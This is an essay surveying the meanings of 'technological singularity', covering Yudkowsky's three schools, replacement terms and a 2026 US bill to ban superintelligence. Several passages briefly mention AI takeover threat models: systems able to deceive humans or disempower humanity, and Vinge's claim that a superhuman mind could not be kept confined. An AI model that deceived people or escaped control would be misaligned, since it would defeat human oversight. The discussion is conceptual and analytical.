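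The failure of prediction is the only idea with its own entry in all three of the three-part lists, although Bostrom wanted to remove it from the definition. Sandberg credits Bostrom with first noticing the three groups that cover most usage, but Bostrom's list included superintelligence but not the feedback loop. Someone who expects people to design every new generation of machines could accept Bostrom's Superintelligence and reject Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion.

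### Which entries are theses

Yudkowsky knew of other definitions. His 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute names an unwanted fourth meaning, "Apocalyptism", for the vague impression that some nerds expect something enormous to happen. He left out the more serious alternatives because he found they usually lacked separate premises and conclusions. His example was the Extropians' definition of the singularity as "the time when technological development will be at its fastest". He asked what made that moment interesting apart from its definition, and what followed from it. He wrote that a view needs "an internal structure of argument" to count as a school of thought, or even a thesis.

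The definition he quotes does fail this test, but the idea behind it doesn't have to. Sandberg's argument is that the universe may contain only a finite number of useful facts, and the remaining ones may get harder to find as we learn more, so knowledge would follow an S-curve. Each decade after the inflexion point would then add less than the one before, and history would consist of a long primitive period and a long advanced one with a brief transition between them. Modis has derived dates from his version. The premises may be false, but the idea is still a thesis by Yudkowsky's standard.

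The complexity disaster also passes the test, because it starts from the benefits and costs of size and predicts crises at shorter and shorter intervals. Heylighen's version of the phase transition passes too. The emergence of superintelligence fails, because it names an event with no reason to expect it and no account of what would follow, although it was the official definition of the institute where Yudkowsky worked. Infinite progress also fails, because it describes only the shape of a curve and needs a separate model to explain why anything would follow it. Self-improving technology has premises and a conclusion, but its conclusion is accelerating change, so it makes sense to count the two together. That leaves six theses, compared with Yudkowsky's three.

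An entry that fails the test can stay on Sandberg's list, because he was recording how people use a word, and a word can have a meaning without any argument attached. Yudkowsky, by contrast, was counting positions that someone could defend.

Several of the nine entries could also be parts of one story. Better tools might cause acceleration, which leads to machines capable of an intelligence explosion. The explosion would produce superintelligence, which might bring both a new form of society and a failure of prediction. Someone who believed the whole story could use the word for any part of it. But each link could fail, as the linear takeover shows for the link between explosion and superintelligence. Infinite progress can't be part of the same story as the inflexion point if both describe the same quantity, because an S-curve levels off below a fixed limit.

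For this reason it may be more useful to sort the arguments than the meanings. A 2012 post on a philosophy blog, *the singularity overview and framework*, divides the debate into theses about explosion, unfriendliness and inevitability. Each thesis is one point on a scale of possible views, so a person's overall position is a point in a three-dimensional space. Unfriendliness, the idea that a superintelligence would be hostile or harmful to us, appears in none of the lists of meanings, although many people argue about the singularity mainly because of it. The short list is still used, however. *FAI FAQ draft*, written to explain the safety of advanced AI to newcomers, refers readers to Sandberg for the many meanings and then explains only Yudkowsky's three.

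### Newer typologies

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) distinguishes a weak singularity, in which machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, from a strong one, in which it approaches infinity in finite time. The strong definition avoids arguments about where to set the threshold, because a quantity that goes to infinity passes every threshold. The paper therefore concludes that a strong singularity would imply every other kind. But this follows only for definitions that set a threshold for the same quantity, not for the inflexion point, and a strong singularity would leave open Bostrom's question of whether anyone could foresee the results.

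Economists have a definition based on labour. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the singularity is a state in which the world economy and civilisation no longer need human input. A construction company that buys a second crane gains little until it hires a second operator, so a shortage of workers limits the gains from adding machines. Once machines can do every essential task, including research, they replace people instead of depending on them, and in the paper's models the economy can then keep growing by adding machines alone. The paper attributes this definition to Kurzweil, among others, but he defined the singularity by the speed of change and its effects on human life. An economy could become fully automated slowly, with machines that are neither unpredictable nor far more intelligent than people.

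*Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) separates definitions like this one, which focus on economic or social effects, from those about technology and its impact on human biology. It finds a common spirit in the second group and attributes it to "recursive improvement processes", in which people combine existing inventions into new ones. On this account, self-improving technology is the cause, and most other meanings describe its effects from different angles. This explanation works well for Kurzweil and Good, but less well for the complexity disaster, where the same process may end in a breakdown.

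Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds a meaning that doesn't depend on any machine. He distinguishes a technological singularity, a supposed threshold in AI development, from a "social singularity", a break in society that people cause because they expect the threshold to be near. He compares it to a bank run, in which a sound bank fails because enough customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, people who expect superintelligence might form movements for and against it, or change laws and institutions, and so redirect the technology before it reaches the threshold.

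This meaning passes Yudkowsky's test because it has a premise about how people respond to beliefs and a conclusion about where disruption will come from. Unlike the older meanings, it could come true even if every technical forecast were wrong. But Jedlička does not say how large an upheaval must be to count, and he uses historical comparisons to suggest mechanisms rather than to show how likely they are. His term "technological threshold" also does not specify which of the older meanings people would be reacting to. A public that expected steady acceleration might prepare quite differently from one that expected a single machine to overtake everybody in a week.

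## The case for dropping the word

Peter McCluskey, one of thirteen commenters in Hanson's 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea, liked the idea but not its name. He thought the idea jolted people who expect slow, steady change into expecting an S-curve, with a steep stretch ahead. But he thought the mathematical sound of "singularity" encouraged readers with apocalyptic leanings to expect a square wave, a graph that jumps from one level to another. He hoped it was not too late to change the name, and suggested "the transcendence" or "the transcension".

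### What the word suggests

The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, another of the thirteen, took the word literally. He wrote that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term". Equations in physics often give an infinite answer only because they leave out friction or some other loss, and including the loss makes the answer finite. Benford expected glitches and power failures to hold back any small group that tried to leave the rest of humanity behind. Vinge replied that nothing had to become infinite in his version. He conceded in his answer to McCluskey that the suggestion of infinity was probably "the greatest weakness" of the word.

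Ten years later, the software entrepreneur Brad Templeton made the complaint more general in *Better word than "singularity"* (2008). He argues that the word makes no sense to people who know its mathematical meaning, because Vinge's singularity is neither a break at a single point nor a curve going to infinity, and that it conveys nothing to everyone else. He adds that Kurzweil gave the word a big boost in 2005, against Templeton's advice.

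The point about everyone else is the weaker of the two. Many useful scientific terms, such as "entropy", convey nothing at first hearing, and people learn them anyway. A word that gives people a false idea does more damage, and the comments under Templeton's post give an example. One reader thought "an asymptote going to infinity" was among the best descriptions of the singularity, and explained that technology would grow by an extreme amount in a short time. Templeton replied that an extreme amount is not infinity.

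Another reader, Andreas Ehn, did mean infinity. He argued that machines designing ever-faster machines would reach infinite computing power within four years if no physical limit stopped them, which he admitted was a big assumption. He called that outcome "a true singularity, worthy of the name". But Vinge and Kurzweil, who did most to popularize the word, both said they weren't forecasting an infinity.

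Templeton wanted to call the event "the Takeoff", which avoids the implication of infinity. But "Takeoff" suggests speed and height, and leaves out the limits of understanding, which he cared about. In the same discussion, he explained that a singularity would produce a world you couldn't understand however much information anyone gave you. He thought a hunter-gatherer from Java could learn to live in our society with enough education, but *Homo erectus* could not.

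The religious overtones were already a problem in 1998. Max More found "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes" in the idea. The novelist David Brin compared it with earlier hopes of reaching a higher existence through knowledge and skill, including Marxism, Freudianism and the 1950s promise of nuclear power too cheap to meter. Damien Broderick regretted that the forecast dates fell so close to those of "the superstitious".

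These remarks are mostly about the idea rather than the word. A prediction that people will soon become immortal will remind listeners of religion under any name, and the resemblance doesn't show whether the prediction is true. McCluskey's own suggestions would have made the problem worse. Vinge liked "the transcendence" because it removed the infinity, but he noted that people sometimes associate it with religious transformation. Sandberg already thought the Transcension was the version of the idea most likely to stop people from thinking.

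Alexander Chislenko, another contributor to the symposium, preferred "Concept Horizon". He wrote that a horizon implies an observer and moves with the observer, so different people could reach it at different times and from different directions. He thought that most people had already reached theirs, because they had no useful model of where civilisation was going. The name avoids suggesting infinity or religion, but it fits only the event horizon claim, so people who expect an intelligence explosion or forecast computing power from a graph would still need another word.

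### The Singularity Institute's new name

The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, the organisation most closely associated with the word, dropped it from its name in January 2013, for reasons that had little to do with these arguments. Singularity University had acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, in December 2012. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would not confuse the two organisations. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

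*We are now the "Machine Intelligence Research Institute"* (MIRI, 2013) gives mainly marketing reasons for the new name. It was easy to spell and suited a shift toward technical research. It was also very general, and researchers had said they could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow or "partisan". That remark may reflect some discomfort with "singularity", but the announcement does not criticise the word's meaning and mentions that staff and supporters had positive associations with it. The institute kept its mission, "to ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society", which does not use the word.

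Yudkowsky's change of vocabulary is better evidence. In his 2000 letter, he defended "singularity" as the name for the rise of greater-than-human intelligence. In his 2013 report for the renamed institute, he conceded the word to the people he had been arguing with, warning readers not to confuse the intelligence explosion with a general economic or technological speedup, "which is now often termed a 'Singularity'". He kept "intelligence explosion" for Good's loop of machines building smarter machines, which could continue to the point of "vastly exceeding human intelligence".

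The report gives an example of why he needed two terms. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human brains, and found that it would double in size every few months. That would be a singularity in the sense of a speedup. But the model includes nobody smarter than the smartest living person and doesn't cover whether a smarter mind could design its own successor, so it has no intelligence explosion.

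### Bostrom's reasons

In 1997 Bostrom wanted to keep the word "singularity" for the upheaval and call the limit on prediction "the horizon", but by 2014 he had given up on the word. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) writes that people have used it "confusedly in many disparate senses" and that it has acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura of techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he thought he could be clearer without the word. He kept one of the senses, the intelligence explosion, and was particularly interested in the machine superintelligence it might produce.

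Dropping the word also freed Bostrom from having to defend other people's evidence. His book opens with the history of economic growth, and he calculates that another jump as large as the agricultural and industrial revolutions would leave the world economy doubling about every two weeks. But he gives this pattern little weight and says that the case for taking machine intelligence seriously doesn't depend on fitting curves to the past. Showing that Kurzweil's graphs were wrong would therefore not refute Bostrom, though readers could easily have thought it did if he had made his case under the heading of "the singularity".

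His reason is practical and depends on his subject. An author comparing all three claims would still need a name for the group.

AISafety.info, an introductory website on AI safety, describes "singularity" as an inconsistent term that the AI alignment community no longer uses much. It gives no counts to support this, and people outside that community still use the word. Kurzweil put it in the title of his 2024 book, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used it again in a 2025 essay.

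### What each replacement keeps

Later in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom tentatively defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". This describes a level of ability, which a machine could reach through an intelligence explosion or through the work of human engineers without help from earlier machines.

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, also names a level of ability, but a lower one. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, and Ben Goertzel and other AI researchers popularised it in the following decade. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition ties the level to jobs rather than to thought in general, so the threshold depends partly on the economy. If machines took over most of today's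 jobs and people moved into new ones, a system that once qualified as AGI might no longer qualify.

In a 2016 post, *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy defined transformative AI as AI that "precipitates a transition comparable to (or more significant than)" the agricultural or industrial revolution. The definition does not mention ability, so someone deciding how to spend money on AI risk can use it without settling whether machines think or can do everything a person can. But nobody can apply it with confidence until the transition is well under way, just as an observer in 1790 would have had trouble saying that the steam engine was transformative.

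Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, then objected to the term AGI for much the same reasons others had given against "singularity". In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he called it imprecise, said it had gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype", and wrote "powerful AI" instead. He meant a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields" that could work alone for days or weeks on tasks people do at a computer, and whose owners could run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In the same essay, he used "the Singularity" as a label for a view he rejects, that superior intelligence would transform the world within seconds or days.

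In recursive self-improvement, an AI system improves the process that produces its own abilities or those of its successors. An "intelligence explosion" also requires this loop to continue until the AI far exceeds human intelligence. According to AISafety.info, the loop could be gradual, or at least start that way, and superintelligence could also arrive suddenly without it.

Four imaginary cases show how easily one of these terms can apply when another doesn't. The columns use OpenAI's definition of AGI, Bostrom's of superintelligence and Karnofsky's of transformative AI.

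| Case | AGI | Superintelligence | Transformative AI | Recursive self-improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company builds a system that is slightly better than people at most paid work, and a law stops anyone from using it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Specialised programs make energy and medicine so cheap that society changes as much as it did in the Industrial Revolution | No | No | Yes | No |
| A modest AI system redesigns its own training every month, gaining less each time | No | No | No | Yes |
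| Engineers, without help from AI, build a machine far better than people at nearly everything and keep it in a sealed laboratory | Yes | Yes | No | No |

None of these terms implies a growth curve. If a company announced AGI tomorrow, we wouldn't know from the word whether the next improvement would take a week or ten years. Anyone who thinks progress will be exponential, or become infinite, has to say so separately and give a reason. This is an advantage over "singularity", which suggests a growth curve before anyone has argued for one.

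They also leave out Vinge's claim that we can't foresee or understand what comes after the singularity. It is the only one of the three main claims for which no new term caught on. "Concept Horizon" and "prediction horizon" never spread far beyond the people who already argued about the singularity. Perhaps the companies, funders and governments that adopted the newer vocabulary needed names for things they could build, pay for or forbid, and they couldn't do any of that with a limit on what we can know. People who drop "singularity" can still make Vinge's claim, but they have to spell it out.

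### Superintelligence in a bill

Two of the replacement terms have reached the US Congress. On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in a press release, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders). The bill, which has not become law, would permanently ban developing and deploying superintelligent AI, and would pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had set safety rules. The definitions matter more here than in a philosophical debate because violations could bring up to 20 years in prison in some cases, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

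Sanders and Casar's summary of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* gives two alternative definitions of artificial superintelligence. The first is a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance over "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. This is far below Bostrom's threshold, which requires a machine to greatly exceed people in virtually all domains. Language models can already translate, write programs and answer examination questions about as well as many people who do these things for a living, so a prosecutor could argue that these tasks amount to "a broad range".

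The summary also removes the usual distinction between superintelligence and AGI by counting a machine that matches people as superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that people generally use "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses AGI, which would only equal human reasoning.

Other descriptions of the bill set the threshold higher. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office about systems that "surpass human intelligence". Cappelletti, who saw the bill before its release on 23 September, and Roll Call both write that it covers AI that "exceeds" human cognition or cognitive ability. The sponsors may have changed the wording, since Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they had not yet released the full text at the first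 announcement. Or the shorter descriptions may have left out "match". A system exactly as good as a skilled office worker would be permanently banned under "match or exceed", but under "exceed" the company that made it might only have to wait for the pause to end and a regulator to approve it.

The second meaning in the summary is a system able to "plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity", including by overthrowing or undermining the US government. Doing such harm doesn't require general intelligence. A program that was poor at most intellectual work but extremely good at breaking into computers and designing viruses might qualify. Lawmakers have reason to include such a program, because they want to prevent disasters whatever the machine's other abilities. But including it makes "superintelligence" a name for whatever the bill permanently bans.

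President Donald Trump used the word even more loosely that same week. Roll Call reports that he told the United Nations General Assembly he would call AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He added that whoever wins superintelligence wins. In his usage, the United States already has superintelligence and is ahead of China in it, while in Bostrom's no country has it yet. Sanders urged Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, that week to agree to ban superintelligence. The proposal would have meant quite different things to the people involved.

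### Banning the loop

The bill also forbids systems that have not reached superintelligence but show a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) explains that this means any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. The first is the ability to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Roll Call reports that others include systems' ability to deceive humans, to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and to modify their own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that shows even one of these characteristics.

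The phrase "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) appears only once in the bill, without a definition. It became more important in early November, when Casar posted "Ban RSI" on X. In an interview released on 11 November, he called for a "skinny bill" dealing only with RSI, which he thought might win some Republican support. When the interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the September bill. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a similar plan by Representative Ro Khanna, whose Human Control Over AI Act would ban "self-improving AI" until federal safeguards exist.

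These phrases don't cover the same machines. Good's ultraintelligent machine would have the capacity to automate AI research, but it need not modify its own functions, because the better machine it designs is a separate object. A program that adjusts its own settings to suit a user modifies its own functions, but it may never make any AI more capable. "Self-improving AI" could mean either one.

The libertarian magazine Reason opposes the bill and argues that it would outlaw systems already in use. Its best evidence is the sponsors' press release for the bill, which said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI". It also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to using AI in research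 and development. Reason concedes that people could debate whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier.

That reading is plausible, but "automate" is vague. A program that runs a thousand experiments overnight automates part of AI research, while people still choose the questions and decide what to build next. If partial automation counts, the ban covers ordinary research tools, but if only complete automation counts, a company could escape the ban by having one engineer approve each step. Neither definition matches the danger very closely. An intelligence explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement brings, and a process with an engineer in it could exceed the threshold for an explosion while a fully automatic one fell short. But nobody knows how to measure that return in advance, so it would be hard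 to write into a law.

The newer terms have already started to drift, as "singularity" did. "Superintelligence" has come to mean something closer to AGI, and Trump uses it for all AI. Davidson and colleagues apply "intelligence explosion" to a burst of progress that stops accelerating, which Yudkowsky's definition would exclude. Most of these disagreements are about where to draw a line, though, and drafters can deal with that. Congress could replace "match or exceed" with "greatly exceed", or list the steps of AI research that a machine may not carry out without human approval. No such amendment would have helped with "singularity", because its users disagreed about whether it meant a trend, a feedback loop or a limit on what anyone can know.

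## Whether the three claims contradict one another

Many people who talk about the singularity believe in the trend, the feedback loop and the limit on prediction together. Bailey (2007), in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?*, quotes Yudkowsky telling a San Francisco conference in September 2007 that the three schools of thought "don't imply each other or require each other, but they support each other". Later that month, in the essay "Three Major Singularity Schools", which MIRI (2007) posted on 30 September, Yudkowsky wrote that the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to contradict each other. He complained about people who mash the three schools together into "Singularity paste".

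The table condenses his essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technological change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so we can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely |
| Event horizon | Minds smarter than ours will make the future different in kind | The future after such minds exist is absolutely unpredictable |
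| Intelligence explosion | Technology that improves minds creates a positive feedback loop | Each improvement triggers more than one other of similar size, and the loop rapidly produces superintelligence before it reaches physical limits |

Yudkowsky doesn't explain how the core claims support each other, but most of the explanation is easy to supply. If technology is speeding up, someone is more likely to find a way to improve minds soon, which both of the other claims require. The feedback loop in an intelligence explosion would in turn keep technology accelerating after unaided human researchers reached their limits. The event horizon claim supports the other two less, because a strange future might still be a long way off. None of the core claims guarantees another. For example, people might invent better tools at a rising rate for centuries without ever improving a mind.

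### Computing power in 2099

Yudkowsky's example of a conflict is a forecast for 2099 that extends Moore's law past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. He gives no figures, but suppose that superhuman AI arrives at the start of 2030 and that computing power per dollar has been doubling every 18 months. Extending that trend to the start of 2099 gives 46 doublings, so a dollar would then buy about 70 trillion times as much computing as at the start of 2030.

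Someone who holds the strong claim about accelerating change extends the curve. The 69 years between the two dates allow 46 doublings, so a dollar buys about 7 × 10^13 times as much. The arrival of the AI does not change the calculation. If the doubling time were the sixteen months that Kurzweil reported in 2024, instead of eighteen, the answer would be about 54 times higher.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion thinks progress will rise above the curve. In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky gives a deliberately naive version, a speed explosion like the one Chalmers describes. The first doubling of computing speed takes 18 months and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed would become infinite after 36 months. He doesn't believe this estimate, but he expects that progress would stay far above the old curve.

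Someone who holds the strong event horizon claim cannot answer, because even "more than in 2030" would be a prediction about a world that smarter minds control.

| Date | Curve | Naive explosion | Event horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2030 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Middle of 2031 | 2 | 2 | No answer |
| April 2032 | 2.8 | 4 | No answer |
| August 2032 | 3.4 | 8 | No answer |
| Start of 2099 | 7 × 10^13 | As much as physics allows | No answer |

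The year 2099 is a poor date for comparing the curve with the explosion, because both may have reached physical limits by then. Under the double-exponential formula in Kurzweil's 2001 essay, the computing power that $1,000 buys grows by a factor of about 10^39 between 2030 and 2099, to some 3 × 10^57 calculations per second. An ordinary, irreversible computer at room temperature must use a minimum amount of energy for each operation. If each calculation took one such operation, that $1,000 computer would need the power output of about 25 billion Suns. Colder or reversible computers could use less, but a curve this steep probably has to flatten before the end of the century. The most useful period for comparing the two forecasts is the first few years after superhuman AI arrives.

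### Whether faster engineers would leave the curve

Yudkowsky once put this problem to Kurzweil in person. Kurzweil had a graph that showed a $1,000 computer matching one human brain, then a thousand, then a billion, at the pace of the existing trend. Yudkowsky asked whether it made sense to extend a trend produced by human engineers into a period with minds that had a billion times as much computing power. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence was exactly what would keep Moore's law going. Yudkowsky labels this answer "Kurzweil 2001" because it was off the cuff and Kurzweil may have changed his mind since.

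The reply removes the contradiction if chips become harder to improve at the same rate as their designers become better at improving them. Yudkowsky sees no reason to expect this. We know how fast human engineers improved chips, but not how quickly the problems got harder. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the difficulty began to rise much faster just as machines took over the research. A mind that ran a million times as fast as ours could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. If each doubling still took eighteen months, that mind would spend one and a half million years of its own time on each one.

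Kurzweil's 2001 essay contains both sides of this dispute. He imagines future scientists who are a million times more intelligent and a million times faster than today's, and says that an hour of their work would bring a century of progress in today's terms. Yet in his formula, computing power per dollar doubles every ten months in 2030 and still only about every four months in 2099. Both could be true only if very fast minds could hardly speed up the improvement of computing hardware, perhaps because they had to wait for factories.

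Yudkowsky compares the disagreement with one in economics. For years, economists had observed that unemployment was low when inflation was high. In the 1970s, the American central bank allowed more inflation to reduce unemployment, but employers and workers came to expect the inflation and the relationship changed. The economist Robert Lucas concluded that a regularity observed under one policy may not hold under another. In the same way, Moore's law was observed while human brains designed the chips, and it may not hold once a greater intelligence designs them. A defender of the curve could answer that it has lasted through several kinds of hardware, whereas nobody has experienced superintelligence. Yudkowsky suggests this answer himself, though he says Kurzweil didn't give it.

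I think Lucas's argument supports less than Yudkowsky wants.

It gives a reason to stop trusting the old curve once the designers change, but it doesn't show whether the new curve will be steeper or flatter. To show that it will be steeper, Yudkowsky also needs the premise that faster designers make faster progress, which is plausible for design work but less so for building factories.

An unsigned blog post, *Response to Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), objects that the designers were never constant. Engineers' DNA stayed the same over the past century, but their education, machines and software improved enormously. On this view, Moore's law already includes the effect of computers helping to design computers, so we have no reason to expect a sudden break. Yudkowsky accepts part of this, noting that nobody could design a chip with two billion transistors without a computer's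 help.

The objection makes a sudden break from the curve less likely, but it doesn't show that the curve will hold. Suppose each generation of chips takes 18 months, 12 for human thought and 6 for everything else. Better tools have been shortening parts of the process, but the human brain has not become faster. If an AI does the thinking ten times as fast, the 12 months shrink to little more than one, and the next generation takes about seven months. If AI takes over the thinking one task at a time, progress speeds up gradually rather than suddenly. In both cases progress outpaces the curve, unless the remaining problems get harder fast enough to cancel the gain.

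### Forecasts from beyond the horizon

A dated forecast doesn't conflict with the event horizon claim if it extends no further than the arrival of the first superhuman mind. Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 was for the arrival of such a mind, so he needed the hardware trend to last only until then. Kurzweil expects machines to overtake people well before his date of 2045, so his curve has to hold for years after smarter minds have started to influence it. Under the strong event horizon claim, that period can't be predicted.

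Yudkowsky's essay explains only the conflicts that involve accelerating change, but the event horizon and the intelligence explosion also conflict. To predict that an explosion will continue until it nears physical limits, a forecaster has to assume that the smarter minds will want to keep improving and will find ways to do it. If their behaviour is absolutely unpredictable, nobody can know either of these things, or rule out that the first superhuman machine will solve one mathematical problem and switch itself off.

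The usual way to reconcile the claims is to predict the outcome without predicting the steps, as a chess beginner does when expecting to lose to Deep Blue. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives them to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The visitor can't predict the friend's turns but can expect to arrive at the airport.

*Vingean uncertainty* makes the same point more precisely, with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each move, you estimate how likely Deep Blue would be to choose each legal option, and RandomBlue picks one at random using your probabilities. Your forecast for the next move is then the same for both players, but you expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to make mistakes you can exploit. This is because a surprising move by Deep Blue is probably better than the ones you thought likely, while a surprising move by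 RandomBlue is probably bad. So your forecast of the result can contain information that your forecasts of the individual moves lack.

Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can argue that an AI will try to become more intelligent, because greater intelligence would help it with almost any goal. The AI may still fail, depending on how hard the remaining problems are. A visitor whose friend has offered to drive them to the airport can expect to get there because they also know that the road exists, but a forecaster who knows only what an AI will try to do can't tell whether it will succeed.

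Chess also has boundaries that the wider world lacks. Yudkowsky (2015) points out in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. We may not know any such boundary for a machine that is better than people at everything.

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky uses a mild version of the event horizon claim to defend a fast intelligence explosion. He thinks a superintelligence in the thirteenth century, with no other knowledge of physics or chemistry, might need a long time to build advanced tools, but we can't be certain because we can't list all the options open to a mind much smarter than ours. This is a fair reply to anyone who says rapid progress would be impossible, but it gives no reason to expect rapid progress, since there may also be obstacles we haven't thought of.

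### What each combination gives up

Kurzweil combines all three claims in a few lines of his 2005 questions and answers, which include "an increasingly rapid redesign cycle" for machine intelligence, his 2045 date and his event horizon. He keeps the claim of accelerating change in full, so he has to weaken the other two. The feedback loop must run at the speed set by his curve of accelerating change, rather than at whatever speed the machines can achieve. The event horizon hides the details of the future but leaves its general direction visible.

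Yudkowsky accepts the intelligence explosion in full and treats the curve as a minimum. In a mailing-list post of September 1998, he described a projection from Moore's law as a "least-case argument" and called it "pessimistic", because he expected nanotechnology, quantum computing and self-improving software to disrupt the conditions behind it. AI Impacts similarly suggests that Kurzweil's threshold of a billion times all human intelligence might make sense as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. A curve is a safer guide when used this way, but a war or a ban on chip factories could still push progress below it.

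By 2013 Yudkowsky had also stopped expecting Moore's law to play much of a role in an intelligence explosion, since he thought an AI could improve without waiting for new chips. If so, software could improve explosively while the price of chips stayed on its old curve, and both strong claims might hold for a while, about different quantities. They would conflict once the AI started making chips, and they could hardly both hold until 2099.

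Holding that nothing after the event horizon can be predicted requires weakening the other two claims the most. Accelerating change can then be projected only as far as the first superhuman mind, and the intelligence explosion is reduced to the claim that people could start a feedback loop, with no forecast of where it would lead. Vinge came close to this position in his *Wired* interview, when he called everything after the singularity completely unknowable.

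In his 1993 essay, Vinge asserts all three claims but avoids most of the conflict by putting them in order. The hardware trend leads to superhuman minds, those minds cause a runaway, and the runaway takes the world beyond what we can foresee. He doesn't extend the trend past the first step. In his 2005 talk, he follows the same order, assuming a few more decades of exponential improvement in computing and then asking what it will make possible.

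The 1993 essay also describes what would happen if machines never "woke up". Vinge thought hardware progress would then level off, because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further improvements. So he agreed with Kurzweil that the trend would eventually depend on intelligent machines, but he expected those machines to cause a runaway, which would rule out the steady curve to 2099.

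The intelligence explosion still conflicts with the event horizon. Vinge says he has "only analogies" for what happens a month or two after the singularity, but he still makes forecasts. He argues that people could not keep a superhuman mind confined, and he expects such minds to communicate at far higher rates than speech or writing allows. These forecasts are compatible with a horizon that hides particular events, but not with one that hides everything.

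With that milder horizon, the three claims are compatible. The curve gives a rough range of dates for the first superhuman mind, the feedback loop gives a reason to expect rapid progress afterwards, and the horizon means that no one can describe in advance the course that progress will take. Someone who holds all three could say that a dollar will probably buy far more computing in 2099 than the old curve implies, unless physical limits or the machines' own plans prevent it, but couldn't give a figure.

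## Whether any of the forecasts reaches infinity

In the naive explosion forecast for 2099, computing speed becomes infinite after 36 months, while the old curve gives a finite speed for every date. Whether a growth formula reaches infinity in a finite time can depend on a single exponent.

### Why an exponential has no knee

Exponential growth follows the equation x' = gx, where x is the size of a quantity, x' is its rate of change and g is its constant percentage growth rate. The solution, x = x₀e^(gt), is finite at every date. The curve also has no particular date at which it turns sharply upward. Over any s years, the quantity grows by the same factor, e^(gs), so any two fifty-year stretches of the curve look the same once we rescale the vertical axis.

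People see a bend in an exponential curve, often called the knee, because the graph's vertical axis is scaled to fit the last value. Suppose something doubles every ten years, and we plot a century of it. The curve reaches half the height of the graph in year 90 and seems to turn upward shortly before that. If we plot two centuries instead, the curve reaches half the height in year 190. In year 90 it is at only about 0.05% of the height and looks flat.

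### The exponent that makes the difference

Sandberg discusses a more general equation for the growth of knowledge:

x' = g·x^φ

The exponent φ (phi) sets how strongly the size of x affects its growth. Dividing that growth by x gives the percentage growth rate, g·x^(φ−1). If φ is 1, the rate is constant and growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, the rate falls as x grows, although x keeps rising. If φ is above 1, the rate rises as x grows, and growth is hyperbolic.

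To find out when x becomes infinite, we collect the x terms on one side, x^(−φ) dx = g dt, and integrate from a starting value x₀:

[x₀^(1−φ) − x^(1−φ)] / (φ − 1) = gt

When φ is above 1, the term x^(1−φ) shrinks to zero as x grows without limit. The left side then approaches a finite number, so x becomes infinite at a finite time:

T = 1 / [g(φ − 1)x₀^(φ−1)]

If x₀ = 1 and g = 0.02, x starts out growing at 2% a year. T is then 1/0.02, or 50 years, when φ = 2, and 500 years when φ = 1.1. The last column of the table shows a double exponential of the kind Kurzweil's model produces. Its growth rate also starts at 2%, and that rate grows by 2% a year.

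| Year | φ = 1 (exponential) | φ = 1.1 | φ = 2 | Double exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 5 | 3.4 |
| 49 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 50 | 2.7 | 2.9 | Infinite | 5.6 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 9.3 | – | 595 |
| 400 | 2,981 | 9.8 million | – | about 10^1,294 |
| 500 | 22,026 | Infinite | – | about 10^9,565 |

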